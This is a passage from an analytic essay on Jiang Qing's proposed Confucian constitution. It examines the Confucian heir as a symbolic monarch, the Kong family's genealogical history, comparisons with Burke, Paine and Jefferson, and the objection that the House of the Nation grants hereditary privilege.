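The Duke would also be Jiang's symbolic monarch. Besides representing past and future generations, the monarch is meant to separate the state from the government. Jiang argues that Chinese emperors stood for both, so people could not clearly tell the state from the government. Since loyalty is partly emotional, he thinks people should attach it to someone without political power rather than to the politicians who run the country. Bell finds this plausible in principle, because voters can then judge the politicians less emotionally.

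The reformer Kang Youwei made a similar proposal after the uprising of 1911. *Why Did the Republic So Quickly Become the Mainstream Choice?* (Zou Xiaozhan, 2023) describes how he tried to reconcile monarchists and republicans with a "republic with a symbolic monarch". Kang called a constitutional monarch a sacred wooden puppet and said a country could keep one and still be a republic. Few people took up the idea, and it met strong opposition even among Kang's allies.

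In that debate, the choice between monarchy and republic was called *guoti*, the form of the state. The Chinese name of the House of the Nation, *Guoti yuan*, contains the same word. Wang also reports that Jiang uses it for the symbolic monarchy, as distinct from the form of the legislature or the government. The name suggests that Jiang sees the chamber and the monarch as parts of one institution, which would explain why he puts the monarch in charge of the chamber.

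Many of the monarch's duties would resemble those of European monarchs. He would sign treaties, proclaim laws, appoint civil and military officials, grant pardons and award honours. Jiang also expects him to mediate when power holders quarrel, and to speak out on matters that affect future generations, such as environmental damage.

To be acceptable in today's China, according to Jiang, the monarch must satisfy five conditions:

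1. The family is noble and ancient.
2. Its nobility is political in character.
3. The monarch can clearly show direct and unbroken descent.
4. The lineage is so distinctive that no other family could compete with it.
5. The citizens universally respect and accept the person who inherits it.

Jiang rules out the descendants of emperors and concludes that only the direct heir of Confucius qualifies. Two plausible reasons for ruling out the imperial families are that China has had many ruling houses, so none has a claim that excludes the others, and that each lost power, often after a period of misrule that people still remember.

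Confucius's heir meets the second condition less easily, because Confucius was mainly a teacher and held office only briefly. It helps somewhat that the Gongyang scholars called Confucius an "uncrowned king" and that the Kong family claims descent from Shang kings. *Descendant of the Sage in China* (Marschik, 2017) cites Jiang, among others, for the claim of a direct male line of more than three thousand years.

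Unlike the others, the fifth condition concerns the citizens, not the family. Within living memory, the Communist Party ran a national campaign against Confucius, and many Chinese people today may admire him without wanting his descendant as head of state. If Jiang means "universally" literally, it is doubtful that anyone could satisfy the condition. If he means only that most people would accept the monarch, someone would have to ask them, and a monarch who needs majority approval would resemble the elected president he is supposed to replace.

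Bell worries that the direct heir might lack talent or virtue. He points out that Jiang's conditions owe more to political calculation than to principle, so Jiang could relax them. Bell suggests selecting a random group of Confucius's descendants, several thousand of whom live in Qufu, and choosing the best of the group. This would probably produce a more capable monarch, but it would give up Jiang's fourth condition, that the lineage leave no room for competition, because family members would compete for the position.

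A larger difficulty is that this monarch would have real power. He would choose the members of the House of the Nation, one of the legislature's three chambers, and through them he could block a chief executive or a chief judge. The British monarch also appoints members of the House of Lords, but on the prime minister's advice. Neither Bell nor Wang mentions anyone whose advice the Duke would have to follow. He would also be a strange mediator between the houses, since he would lead one of them. Jiang could solve much of this by letting someone else lead the chamber or choose its members, which would make the monarch more of a figurehead, like Kang's wooden puppet.

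Minzner asks whether the whole plan is a modern invention that Jiang presents as tradition. He points out that China has no monarch to preserve, so Jiang has to invent or reinvent one. Jiang answers that new historical circumstances can require new forms of rule. This is a fair defence of having a legislature, which no dynasty had. It works less well for the Duke's powers, because Jiang chooses the Duke to embody continuity with the past, and no earlier Duke Yansheng appointed lawmakers.

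### How the Kongs became a clan

The Kongs have kept better records than almost any other family in the world, which helps them meet Jiang's demand for clear proof of descent. In *Recording the Person and Recording the Way*, Kong Yong (2020) argues that the Kong clan was not simply a product of descent, because successive rulers created it by honouring Confucius's heirs. They did so especially after the Song dynasty introduced the title of Duke Yansheng, "the duke who continues the sage". The family had an unusual reason to keep records, because the title brought political and economic privileges and the family had to establish who was entitled to share them.

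Early genealogies recorded only the heir in each generation. In 1085 a descendant named Kong Zonghan published a broader genealogy because he was sorry that so many worthy ancestors had left no trace. When the Jurchen invaded in the 1120s, another descendant, Kong Duanchao, fled south and lost the family's papers. He later recovered Kong Zonghan's genealogy from someone in the mountains and updated it.

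The same invasion split the ducal line. The Duke followed the Song court south, while the new rulers of the north recognised another member of the family in Qufu. The family had rival dukes for much of the next century and a half, until the southern claimant gave up the title in 1282, after the Mongols had reunited China. During that time the Kongs could not have met Jiang's fourth condition, because there were competing claimants within the family.

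An older crisis raises different doubts. According to family tradition, a servant's descendant named Kong Mo used the disorder around the fall of the Tang dynasty in 907 to murder the heir, kill nearly all the other descendants of Confucius and take the title for himself. The heir's infant son, Renyu, survived with his mother's family. When he grew up, relatives took his case to the court, which punished Kong Mo and gave Renyu back his rank. Later Kongs honoured Renyu as the restorer of the family.

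Kong Yong doubts the story. It first appears, as far as is known, in a text written in 1329 by the Duke at the time, about four centuries after the supposed murders. There is no mention of it on Renyu's own tombstone, from 964. According to a genealogy preface of 1300, the line did almost die out and the later clan all descended from Renyu, but the cause was the general chaos of the period. The ducal line depends on the identification of a boy who grew up in hiding if the story is true, and the keepers of the family records repeated a legend for centuries if it is not. Neither possibility shows that the line is broken, but either would make the "clearly shown" standard hard to meet.

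Whether or not the story was true, the Kongs used it to divide people with their surname into "inner" Kongs, the real descendants of Confucius, and "outer" or false Kongs, whom they regarded as descendants of Kong Mo. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), keeping out false Kongs became the main purpose of the genealogies. Their compilers excluded sons adopted from other families, sons-in-law who had taken the Kong name, and widows' sons from earlier marriages. One member of the family, writing in 1745, considered false claims worse than omissions and quoted an old saying: "better to lose one true than to recognise one false."

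This severity had practical reasons. The state excused recognised descendants of Confucius from compulsory labour, so impostors had something to gain. Branches of the family in other provinces sent their genealogies to the Duke for his approval and seal. In 1790 the Duke ordered an investigation of a Kong settlement in Yuncheng county, because people were known to claim descent falsely to escape labour duties.

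The Dukes even intervened in marriages. Around 1807 Kong Zhaoqin's family arranged his engagement to a woman from another Kong household. When they realised she was descended from Kong Mo, they called it off, returned the gifts and reported themselves. The Duke's office still struck him off the register, on the ground that Kong Mo's descendants were the family's hereditary enemies.

The rules varied from place to place. A branch in Fujian province allowed a man to adopt his sister's son as an heir, if the boy was dutiful and the genealogy stated where he came from. Still, the Dukes ran a serious system for checking descent, and the House of the Nation would need one too, because seats in a legislature would attract impostors just as tax privileges did. The House would also need to check claims to descend from monarchs, patriots and cultural figures, whose families mostly have no such archive.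 The Duke would presumably make the final decision on these claims as well as on the appointments.

The Dukes themselves did not think descent was enough. Kong Yong finds that they distinguished recording the person, which meant keeping the line of descent in order, from recording the Way, which meant mastering Confucius's teaching and earning a place among those who handed it on. They saw the genealogy as only the outward form of honouring their ancestor, and the teaching as the substance.

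### The Dukes and their rulers

A family that owes its rank to the state may find it hard to oppose whoever controls the state. The Kongs faced this problem in 1915, when Yuan Shikai, president of the new republic, decided to make himself emperor. Qiu Chenjiang (2015), in *Constitution, National Religion and Monarchy*, describes how Yuan's supporters brought the Duke, Kong Lingyi, to Beijing to add Confucian dignity to the campaign. The Duke sent a telegram urging Yuan to take the throne soon and wrote to him directly, asking him to accept the will of the people and of heaven.

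Yuan remarked, with false modesty, that if China were to follow a single line of descent, or something like the papacy, the throne ought to go to the descendants of Confucius, and Kong Lingyi would be the most suitable emperor. This was close to the argument Jiang would make a century later. Qiu compares the Duke to a puppet. Yuan abandoned his monarchy in March 1916, after widespread revolt, and died that June.

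Kong Lingyi's loyalty gained little for Confucianism. Yuan was happy to sacrifice to Confucius, but he opposed making Confucianism a religion, and the assemblies he controlled kept it out of the constitution. The Duke was no more cautious in 1917, when a general briefly restored the last Qing emperor. The court granted him a ceremonial honour, and he sent a formal letter of thanks. A Beijing weekly later joked that he had turned out to be a Qing loyalist.

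Chen Huanzhang, who ran the Confucian Association, by contrast refused to join the campaign for the monarchy, even though Yuan hinted that he should and had him watched. This account comes from a biography by an admiring student, who may be biased, but Qiu also finds no evidence that the association urged Yuan to take the throne. Chen had no hereditary title to lose. One case can't show that heirs are always more compliant than scholars, but this one doesn't support the idea that descent from Confucius makes a person independent.

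The Nationalist government abolished the dukedom in 1935 and made Kong Decheng, Kong Lingyi's son, the Sacrificial Official to Confucius. The new office was still hereditary and came with a salary and the rank of a cabinet minister. Its only legal duty was to offer the annual sacrifice to Confucius. Kong Decheng later lived in Taiwan, where the Nationalists had moved after losing the civil war. According to Marschik, he sat in the National Assembly, headed the branch of government that manages the civil service, and taught at several universities. He also performed sacrifices in South Vietnam as part of an effort to build an anti-Communist alliance of Confucian countries.

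His successor, Kung Tsui-chang, took over in 2008, and the position has been unpaid since then. Since 2009, a woman can inherit it if there is no male heir. Kung leads the ceremony in Taipei every 28 September and has founded an association to promote Confucianism. He has also conducted rites in Qufu, where the local university made him an honorary dean. The Sacrificial Officials have also served as senior advisers to Taiwan's president, though Marschik notes that they did so only when the Nationalist Party was in power.

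Jiang's candidate for the throne of China therefore holds his office under the rival government in Taipei. Marschik sees an opportunity in this, because people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait respect the heir, who might one day serve as the symbol of a united China. Each government may also honour him because he is useful to it. Song emperors, Jurchen conquerors, Yuan Shikai and the Nationalists all had reasons to keep a descendant of Confucius close, and these descendants usually cooperated. That is probably one reason the line has lasted so long.

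Jiang could reply that his constitution would change the relationship. The Duke would hold his position by right instead of by a ruler's favour, so he could risk being brave. This might work, as secure tenure seems to help judges. The Academy could still recall the Duke, but he would not depend on the politicians whose appointments his chamber considered.

A habit of cooperation does little harm in a monarch who only signs laws and awards honours, but it would matter more in the House of the Nation, which has to consent before anyone can become chief executive. If Jiang's constitution had been in force in 1915, Kong Lingyi would have chosen every member of one of the three chambers that could have refused to accept Yuan Shikai.

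## How far does Jiang's argument agree with Edmund Burke's?

Jiang largely agrees with Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, about what a state is. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke argued that the French were wrong to tear up their institutions and start again from theory, because a state belongs to more people than happen to be alive in it. But Burke was defending institutions that still worked, so his argument is much less help to Jiang in rebuilding ones that have gone.

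### Jiang as Burke's translator

Jiang knew Burke's work at first hand, as one of the three translators of *Freedom and Tradition*, a Chinese selection of Burke's political writings that the Commercial Press in Beijing published in 2001. Another of the translators was Wang Ruichang, presumably the scholar of that name who later wrote a biography of Jiang and a chapter on Jiang's thought in Fan's collection.

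According to that chapter, the legitimacy of earth is the most controversial of the three kinds, and Jiang cites Burke in its defence. Burke wrote that a citizen should approach the faults of the state "as to the wounds of a father". He was horrified by children who would chop up an aged parent and throw the pieces into a magician's kettle, hoping to make him young again. (In Greek myth, Medea tricked King Pelias's daughters into killing him this way.) Wang Ruichang extends the comparison on Jiang's behalf, arguing that if the state is a father, historical continuity is his lifeblood.

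Burke's image of the state as a wounded father suits his own argument better than Jiang's. The English state still existed in 1790, so Burke could ask his readers to repair its faults. It is harder to say which state is the father in Jiang's case. If it is the present Chinese state, Jiang should be repairing its faults, yet he proposes to replace the legislature, the head of state and the official doctrine. If it is the imperial state, which ended in 1912, Jiang is trying to revive it, which is closer to Medea's promise to make an old father young again.

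Other Chinese thinkers besides Jiang were reading Burke. Yi Yan (1997), in *Rereading Burke's "Reflections on the Revolution in France"*, dates Chinese scholars' interest in him to the 1990s. In *Anti-Democratic Liberalism or Democratic Liberalism?*, the philosopher Gan Yang (1997) criticized the climate in which this interest grew, describing a new conservative ideology that praised gradual English reform, condemned the French Revolution, and used the contrast to belittle democracy. Unlike these writers, who took a method of reform from England, Jiang took from Burke an account of what a nation owes its ancestors.

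### Burke's arguments

Burke agreed with his opponents that society is a contract, but he denied that it resembles a deal between traders in pepper and coffee, which the parties can dissolve when it is no longer profitable. He thought a state serves science, art and virtue, which take many generations to achieve, so the partners include "those who are dead, and those who are to be born". The living cannot dissolve the partnership because they are only some of the partners.

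Burke took another image from the law of landed estates. Entailed land passes down a fixed line of heirs, and each holder may live off it but may not sell it. Burke claimed that the English, from Magna Carta in 1215 to the Declaration of Right in 1689, had always treated their liberties as "an entailed inheritance" rather than basing them on the rights of man in general. He thought this made the liberties safer, because an heir can point to a title, whereas a claim of abstract right depends on a theory that others may dispute. The image also allows for improvement, since an heir may drain a field or add a wing to the house.

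By "prejudice" Burke meant an opinion that people hold from habit, without reasoning it out. He defended it by appealing to accumulated experience, arguing that each person's private stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He added that prejudice works quickly, since someone with settled habits does not have to decide in a crisis whether promises matter. He wanted philosophers to look for the wisdom hidden in a prejudice before they attacked it, and was confident that they would usually find some, but he did not conclude that every custom is right.

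Burke's most ambitious argument is from prescription. He set it out in a speech, published after his death, that he prepared for a May 1782 debate on a motion to inquire into the representation of the Commons. In property law, a family that has held land openly for long enough acquires a title to it, even if nobody can now show how the family first got it. Burke extended the rule to governments. The authority of the British constitution, he said, was simply "that it has existed time out of mind". He added that if a nation has long flourished under a settled form of government, there is a presumption in favour of that government against any untried project. He also thought a constitution's long survival was better evidence of what a nation had chosen than a vote held on a single day, because it reflected "a deliberate election of ages and of generations".

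Prescription goes further than any of the four grounds for continuity because, if Burke is right, it gives a government a right to rule. But it gives that right to whoever already holds power, which is a problem for Jiang. Burke wrote in the *Reflections* that long usage "mellows into legality governments that were violent in their commencement." The House of the Nation has never met, so prescription can't support its claim to rule. It gives the Communist Party some support, although seventy-five years in power is hardly long enough to count as immemorial.

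Feng Keli (2015), in *The Legal Sources of Burke's Conservative Thought*, traces Burke's view of history to the common law. Burke began to study law in London in 1750 and left after two years without qualifying, but Feng thinks the training stayed with him. Common-law judges make law by settling actual disputes, and later judges can refine a rule that has worked badly. Burke's training in this tradition would explain why he trusted old institutions as much for the long process of trial and correction behind them as for their age.

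### Where they agree

Both men think that a nation extends through time, so the voters of any one year cannot speak for all of it. Jiang infers this from the fact that the state was handed down. Burke adds the reason that a state's most important tasks take longer than a lifetime. Jiang could use this reason too, since it fits his standard example of climate change well.

Jiang and Burke also both link continuity to inheritance. Jiang holds that only a hereditary monarch can embody the state's long life, and Burke wrote that the English knew from experience of no way to preserve their liberties except under a hereditary crown. But Burke was describing a crown that already existed, and he did not insist on strict descent. The English drove out James II in 1688, and in 1701 parliament settled the succession on Sophia of Hanover and her Protestant heirs, passing over more than fifty Catholics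 with better claims by blood. Burke accepted both decisions and called the first a small and temporary departure from the strict order of succession. Jiang's third condition for a monarch, direct and unbroken descent, would have ruled out the royal family that Burke defended.

Burke and Jiang both oppose imported political blueprints, but Burke's objection is narrower. He compared the English admirers of the Revolution to smugglers who passed off French goods as British. But he also told the French that, if they could no longer discern their own old constitution, they might have looked to Britain, where people had kept the old common law of Europe alive. He objected to untried theories but accepted a well-tried foreign model, at least between neighbours with a shared legal past. For Jiang, a century of success in Britain would not give parliamentary democracy any historical legitimacy in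 China.

Burke's record on India brings him closer to Jiang. He spent years attacking the East India Company's treatment of Indians and their institutions, and reminded the Commons that India had been civilised while the British "were yet in the woods". Burke would probably have sympathised with Jiang's anger at Chinese liberals who, according to Bell, begged American legislators to impose democracy on China.

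Some Chinese scholars see a parallel with English conservatism in parts of the Confucian classics. *Justice and Order* (Li Bo and Zhao Wanhua, 2024) compares Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius himself, with John Locke, since both treated a ruler as a trustee who loses his position if he betrays the people. It compares Confucius, who condemned tyranny but put order first, with the English conservatives, who held that the king was under the law but was not the people's agent. If this reading is right, a Confucian who wants to follow the classics still has to choose between a position like Burke's and one like the theory of government that Jiang rejects.

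### Rebuilding a broken tradition

In 1790 Britain still had the monarchy, parliament and church that Burke defended. Xiao Gongqin (1997) makes much of this in *The Intellectual Origins of Contemporary Chinese Neo-Conservatism*, his reply to Gan. He contrasts Burke with Joseph de Maistre, a French-speaking reactionary who wanted the old order back. Burke accepted what he called "the great law of change", and Xiao thinks he could be so moderate because the English tradition was already constitutional and commercial. (Xiao also says that Burke supported the French Revolution until the Jacobins took power. This is a mistake, since the *Reflections* came out well before that.)

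Jiang's position is very different. Wang Ruichang writes that by the late twentieth century Confucianism had become "virtually extinct" on the mainland. Jiang told a conference in Hong Kong in May 1989 that even Confucianism's homeland did not accept it as the authentic culture. The American writer Peter Viereck, in a passage from *Conservatism Revisited* on the website The Great Thinkers, thought it imprecise to call counter-revolutionaries conservative if they defied the principle of continuity. A Chinese conservative who wants to replace nearly all of China's current institutions risks fitting this description.

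The length of the break, however, is not the real problem, because Burke told the French that they too could have restored an interrupted constitution. Their old assembly, the Estates-General, had not met between 1614 and 1789, but he thought they still possessed "the foundations, of a noble and venerable castle" and could have rebuilt its walls. He even said that if they disliked their recent ancestors, they could have claimed descent from earlier ones. Jiang does this when he reaches back past the twentieth century. If the Estates-General could be restored after 175 years, a break of a little over a century should not rule out restoring Confucian government.

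But Burke had a known institution in mind, whose three orders of clergy, nobles and commoners still existed. He praised the English for making the same sort of repair in 1660 and 1688, when they had no king and used the sound parts of their constitution to replace the missing one. No dynasty had anything like the House of the Nation, so creating it would not replace a missing part.

Burke thought that making or reforming a state was an experimental science, "not to be taught *à priori*". By this standard Jiang's method is as suspect as his chamber. His aim, as Wang Shaoguang quotes it, is to offer China's future reformers a "theoretically possible" option. His main authority is the Gongyang school, whose scholars believed that Confucius had hidden a blueprint for reform in the *Annals*, to go unused until a later sage decoded it, as another chapter in Fan's collection explains. Burke blamed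 the French Revolution partly on men of letters who wanted to remake society from their books, and he would surely have been wary of such a sage.

Jiang has two replies. The first is that the culture has survived, and a fair amount of evidence now supports this. Wang Ruichang describes children's classes in reciting the classics, television lecturers who suddenly became famous, and "national studies" courses that are fashionable among businessmen and civil servants. Yao Zhongqiu goes further and argues that the tradition has been repairing itself since the 1980s. Lineage organisations have returned to the villages, along with old customs and private property. The preamble to the 1982 constitution opens with the length of China's history, whereas the constitutional texts of 1949 and 1954 opened with ideology.

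Some of this evidence proves little, because private property is not unique to Confucians. The rest shows that families and communities have kept or recovered a good deal of Confucian practice, but not that any Confucian political institution has survived on the mainland. That gap matters because Jiang's proposal concerns political institutions.

His other reply is that new times need new forms of rule. *Jiang Qing and Fundamentalism* questions whether such a self-conscious project deserves the name of traditionalism. But novelty alone should not disqualify it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, most commentators regard conservatism itself as a modern philosophy that took shape only after the French Revolution. In *Qian Mu's guoshi dagang*, Chang (2024) finds the same predicament in the historian Qian Mu, an earlier Chinese conservative who had to modernise the tradition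 to preserve it.

Some of Jiang's institutions adapt older ones. Bell explains that the Academy follows a proposal by the seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi, who wanted an academy of scholar-officials to question the emperor and judge his policies. The Academy would also record leaders' words and deeds through a Historical Records Office and award posthumous titles to restrain the living, both of which recall imperial practice. The precedent is mixed, since Huang's essay circulated secretly for some 250 years and no emperor tried his idea. Still, the Academy has a much clearer precedent than the House of the Nation, the one chamber whose whole purpose is to represent continuity.

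A reformer who followed Burke would start from institutions that people still use. Yao does this for villages, arguing that a constitution should keep the powers of official village bodies narrow so that lineages can continue to do some of the work of government, both competing and cooperating with those bodies. The national equivalent might be the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that dates from 1949 and already has seats for religious groups and public figures. Puyi, the last emperor, sat in it in the 1960s, and Kong Demao, a sister of the last Duke Yansheng, did so later. It has no vote on legislation and the Party controls it, so Jiang would find it a poor substitute for the House of the Nation. But it already exists, and reformers could gradually give it more independence and see what happened.

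Other Chinese admirers of Burke have drawn a conclusion of this kind. In *Naturalization and Conservative Constitutionalism*, Gao Quanxi and Tian Feilong discuss how to make him useful in China. Tian thinks the reforms since 1978 have been Burkean in method. Gao wants freedom to develop gradually out of Chinese practice, which he compares to slow cooking. He respects Confucian culture but, as his translator David Ownby notes, wants nothing to do with Confucian politics. Respecting the culture does not require supporting the politics. Huang Yushun (2023), in *What Should Confucians "Conserve"?*, divides Confucian cultural conservatives into two types, one being twentieth-century New Confucians such as Mou Zongsan. Mou wanted to keep Confucian moral thought and called democracy the final form of politics.

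Liang Xiao (2021) makes a more basic, Marxist objection in *A Critique of Burke's Conservative Nihilism about Revolution*. Liang denies that intellectuals cause revolutions by seducing the masses with utopias, and argues that revolutions happen because conflicts within a society build up to a crisis, and that ordinary people can judge from daily experience where their interests lie. Liang is repeating the Party's own account of how it came to power, and so has no reason to question it. But it is a good objection to Jiang, who blames imported ideas for much of what went wrong in twentieth-century China. Conservatives also claim to judge institutions by experience, and by 1911 many people who had lived under the imperial system thought it had failed. Even the Qing court had lost confidence in parts of it, and abolished the civil service examinations in 1905.

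### Heaven and providence

Jiang ranks heaven above history, and Burke also believed in an order above the state. He called each state's contract a clause in "the great primaeval contract of eternal society", which joins the visible world to the invisible one. In his view, God gave human beings a nature that virtue can perfect, and willed the state as a means to that end. Rulers should therefore think of their power as a trust for which they will answer to God. Doi Yoshinori, in *Edmund Burke's Political Conservatism*, connects this belief with the argument from inheritance, since Burke thought a constitution passed down through the generations followed the pattern of nature, and so of divine providence.

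Scholars disagree about how much weight to give this. The Taiwanese historian Yang Suxian describes a group of scholars, prominent around 1960, who thought Burke had revived the ancient doctrine of natural law, a moral law that binds every government. The British historian J. H. Plumb dismissed Burke as an anti-intellectual who replaced reason with instinct and religion.

Burke's conduct supports the natural-law reading. In 1788 he opened the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, whose defenders argued that arbitrary rule was customary in Asia. Burke mocked this as "geographical morality" and insisted that extortion and oppression were the same crimes everywhere. He and Jiang agree that a practice does not become acceptable because it is old, so neither could defend foot-binding by its age.

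Burke and Jiang disagree about who should apply the higher standard. Burke brought his case against Hastings before the House of Lords, where bishops sat but had no veto of their own. He also disliked clergymen who preached on public affairs, writing that "politics and the pulpit are terms that have little agreement." Jiang would give experts in sacred texts a chamber that could veto any law.

The past has considerably more authority in Burke's thought than in Jiang's constitution. Burke thinks people learn about providence largely from what has lasted, so someone who appeals to God against an old and tolerable institution needs a very strong case. Jiang instead ties heaven's authority to particular books, and the interpreters of those books can overrule the House of the Nation whenever they choose.

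### Paine, Jefferson and the rights of the living

The most famous reply to Burke came from Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution. Burke had quoted the parliament of 1689, which submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever". Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could bind later generations, because each generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it. He called the wish to govern "beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. Old laws stay in force, he argued, because the living have chosen not to repeal them. He also rejected the comparison with landed estates, since people are not property and one generation cannot bequeath another.

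Paine added that anyone who appeals to antiquity can find a thousand authorities who contradict one another. England's past included the Norman Conquest of 1066, and he argued that a government founded on conquest had no rightful claim to rule. According to Gao and Tian, Burke cared less about how a government had begun than about whether free institutions had grown up under it. Li Haimo, in *England's Layered Constitutional History*, adds that Burke acknowledged the cruelty of the Conquest but saw it as one layer of a constitution that had absorbed it.

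This is a reasonable defence of Britain, but it would be a problem for Jiang's argument, because the republic and the Party could count as layers of China's constitution too.

Thomas Jefferson made the case for the living more exactly in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not damage it. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He rounded this up to nineteen years and concluded that no generation should leave debts that take longer than that to repay. He also argued that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because enforcing it longer would be "an act of force, and not of right."

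In his reply of February 1790, Madison pointed out that the dead also leave improvements, and that those who enjoy them can fairly be asked to pay some of the cost. Generations do not replace one another all at once every nineteen years, so it makes more sense to assume that people accept the existing laws until they repeal them. A government that kept expiring would also lose the respect that people give to old things. Madison was using something like Burke's argument, and Jiang's argument from stability, to defend a constitution that had been in operation for less than a year.

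Paine and Jefferson most weaken Jiang's argument from duty, or at least the half of it that concerns the dead. If past generations have no authority over the living, leaving them out does not make an election defective, and the symbolic monarch does not need to represent them. The arguments from experience and stability are unaffected because they rest on what is useful to people now. Much of the argument from identity also survives. Paine could hardly object to Confucian institutions if living Chinese people wanted them, though he would insist that the people be asked.

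Jiang can reply that his House of the Nation would not let the dead govern the living, as Paine objected, because the other two houses could always outvote it on legislation. He could also base his case on the claims of the unborn instead of the dead. Jefferson would support him there, because someone with a usufruct may not ruin the land for the next holder. But this would make the case for filling the chamber with descendants much weaker, since a climate scientist would have a better claim to a seat than a descendant of the Tang emperors if the chamber's purpose were to protect future generations.

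## Is the House of the Nation a grant of hereditary privilege?

Under Jiang's constitution, a descendant of a Tang emperor could become a lawmaker because of his ancestry, a qualification most Chinese citizens could never meet. His claim would be weak, because his ancestry would only make him eligible for appointment by the Duke Yansheng. The Duke's own claim would be much stronger, since he would inherit both his position and the power to choose every member of the chamber.

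Critics can object that the House treats citizens unequally, that descent does not make anyone a competent legislator, that the Duke answers to no electorate, and that Confucians themselves condemned hereditary office. Jiang answers each objection, but his answers justify the ordinary members' seats better than the Duke's.

### Equality

Descent from Mencius cannot be acquired by effort, whereas anyone may hope to become a history professor or a judge, however poor the odds. A constitution that counts ancestry towards a seat in the legislature therefore ranks citizens from birth.

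Jiang does not accept that citizens have equal claims to rule. In an interview that Wang quotes, he says that people differ greatly in moral attainment, some being sages and others ordinary, and that this difference matters for who should govern. According to Bell, he also remarks that even today's Maoists would hardly want Professor Wang to work on an assembly line in Dongguan while a factory worker gave his lectures. That is a fair point, but Wang's children have no claim to his job either. If moral attainment justifies political power, then power should go to the people who have attained it, and Jiang would need a further argument to show that sages pass it on to their descendants.

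His stronger reply is that every society has elites and the realistic choice is between kinds of elite. Wang's own figures support this. In the early 2000s, at least half of the hundred United States senators were millionaires, as were 123 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives. Wang also cites research by the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that senators responded most to the views of people with high incomes and sometimes responded negatively to the views of the poor. Compared with this, a few seats for the descendants of sages may seem to add little unfairness.

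But Jiang describes the elite he wants as "an elitism of knowledge and ability, not of money or wealth." Ancestry is neither knowledge nor ability, and is closer to inherited wealth. Wang, by contrast, sees no need for a constitution that strengthens elites further, because the share of workers and peasants in China's National People's Congress, by his figures, fell from 51.1 percent in 1975 to 18.46 percent in 2003.

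Jiang can also point out that ten of his fourteen categories of member have nothing to do with birth. If the Duke gave every category the same number of seats, descendants would hold 29 percent of them. Britain's hereditary peers had a smaller share when parliament removed them this year, about a tenth of the House of Lords according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords* (2026). Descendants with 29 percent of the seats could decide close votes, and the fairness of a hereditary seat does not depend on how many such seats there are.

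That leaves his claim that only inheritance can express the continuity of the state. He makes this claim about the monarch, where it is somewhat persuasive. People can see that a family which has held a position for centuries connects them with the past, whereas an elected president reminds them of the last election. But one such family is enough, and it doesn't need a vote in the legislature. The claim doesn't support giving seats to the descendants of various emperors, generals and poets, most of whom the public would not recognise.

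### Seventy-eight steps back to Confucius

The claim also assumes that descent from the great figures of the past is rare. The Kong family counts Confucius as the first generation and Kung Tsui-chang, the present heir, as the 79th, so 78 steps separate them. The number of places in Kung's family tree doubles with each step back, from two parents to four grandparents and so on, and after 78 steps it reaches 2^78, or about 3 × 10^23.

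Perhaps a hundred million people were alive in the world at the time of Confucius. To fill the tree, each of them would have to appear in it about three million billion times on average. Some appear far more often than others, and many don't appear at all. The same ancestors recur because distant cousins marry each other, usually without knowing it. As we trace the tree back from the present, this starts to happen long before we reach the time of Confucius. The 78 steps cover about 2,500 years, or 32 years each, so the creation of the dukedom in 1055 lies about 28 steps back. By then the tree already has 268 million places, more than twice the population of China at the time.

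Everyone else in China has a family tree of the same size, and the trees overlap. *Modelling the Recent Common Ancestry of All Living Humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) starts with a simple model in which people choose partners at random from a population of constant size *n*. In this model, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂ *n* generations ago, which is 26 generations for a population of 50 million. Anyone who lived about 1.77 times as far back, or 45 generations ago, and has living descendants is an ancestor of the entire population, and Confucius lived 78 generations ago.

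People mostly choose partners from nearby and from their own social group rather than at random, so the three researchers also ran computer simulations with continents, countries, towns and limited migration. On cautious assumptions, the most recent common ancestor of everyone now alive lived around 1400 BCE. On looser assumptions, the date moved to the first century CE. A few thousand years before that, each person was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one alive today.

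These dates depend on guesses about migration, and Confucius, born in 551 BCE, falls between the two estimates for the common ancestor. The simulations therefore do not show that he is an ancestor of everyone alive today. The dates for China alone should be more recent, since the worldwide figures have to allow for remote islands and for continents with little contact. If Confucius has living descendants at all, most Han Chinese people are probably among them, though nobody can trace how, and they probably also descend from many ordinary people of his time.

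One path out of the 2^78 sets the Kongs apart, the path that runs only through men. Even this is not very rare, since the 2009 edition of the family genealogy lists about two million people. The Duke stands out among them because his branch is senior under a rule that favors the eldest son.

This rule excludes every line that passes through a woman. Kong Demao, the last Duke's sister, was as closely related to Confucius as her brother, and her children are as closely related to him as her brother's are. But her children belong to their father's lineage, so on the usual reckoning they could not claim a seat as descendants of Confucius.

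Jiang has a good reply to this, which is that a lineage is a social institution. Chinese families passed on surnames and the duty of ancestral sacrifice through sons, and the public recognises the Kongs because they did so for longer than almost anyone. On this view, the Kongs have inherited a recognised role with its duties from Confucius, so it would not matter much if the biological line had broken. (If one recorded father in a hundred was not the biological father, the chance of 78 correct links in a row would be 0.99^78, or about 46 percent.)

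People can revise a social role, however, and Taiwan's government has already revised this one by letting a woman inherit the sacrificial office if there is no male heir. If a woman ever does inherit it, the line would continue through her children, and it would be hard to explain why the children of all the earlier daughters did not count. If Jiang defends the male line because it is customary, he also has to accept that the custom discriminates against half the population. He could drop the male-line rule, but then nearly everyone might qualify.

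### Competence

People do not inherit knowledge of history. A descendant of the Song emperors may be an accountant who has not studied history since school, and his vote would count the same as that of a professor who had studied the Song dynasty for forty years.

Jiang's best answer comes from another part of his constitution, under which, according to Bell, the Academy would set examinations to test whether the people who serve in state bodies are fit to help govern. If that includes the House of the Nation, the accountant would have to study before he could take his seat. But neither Bell nor Wang lists an examination among the chamber's own rules. And if everyone has to pass one, it is the examination that shows who is competent.

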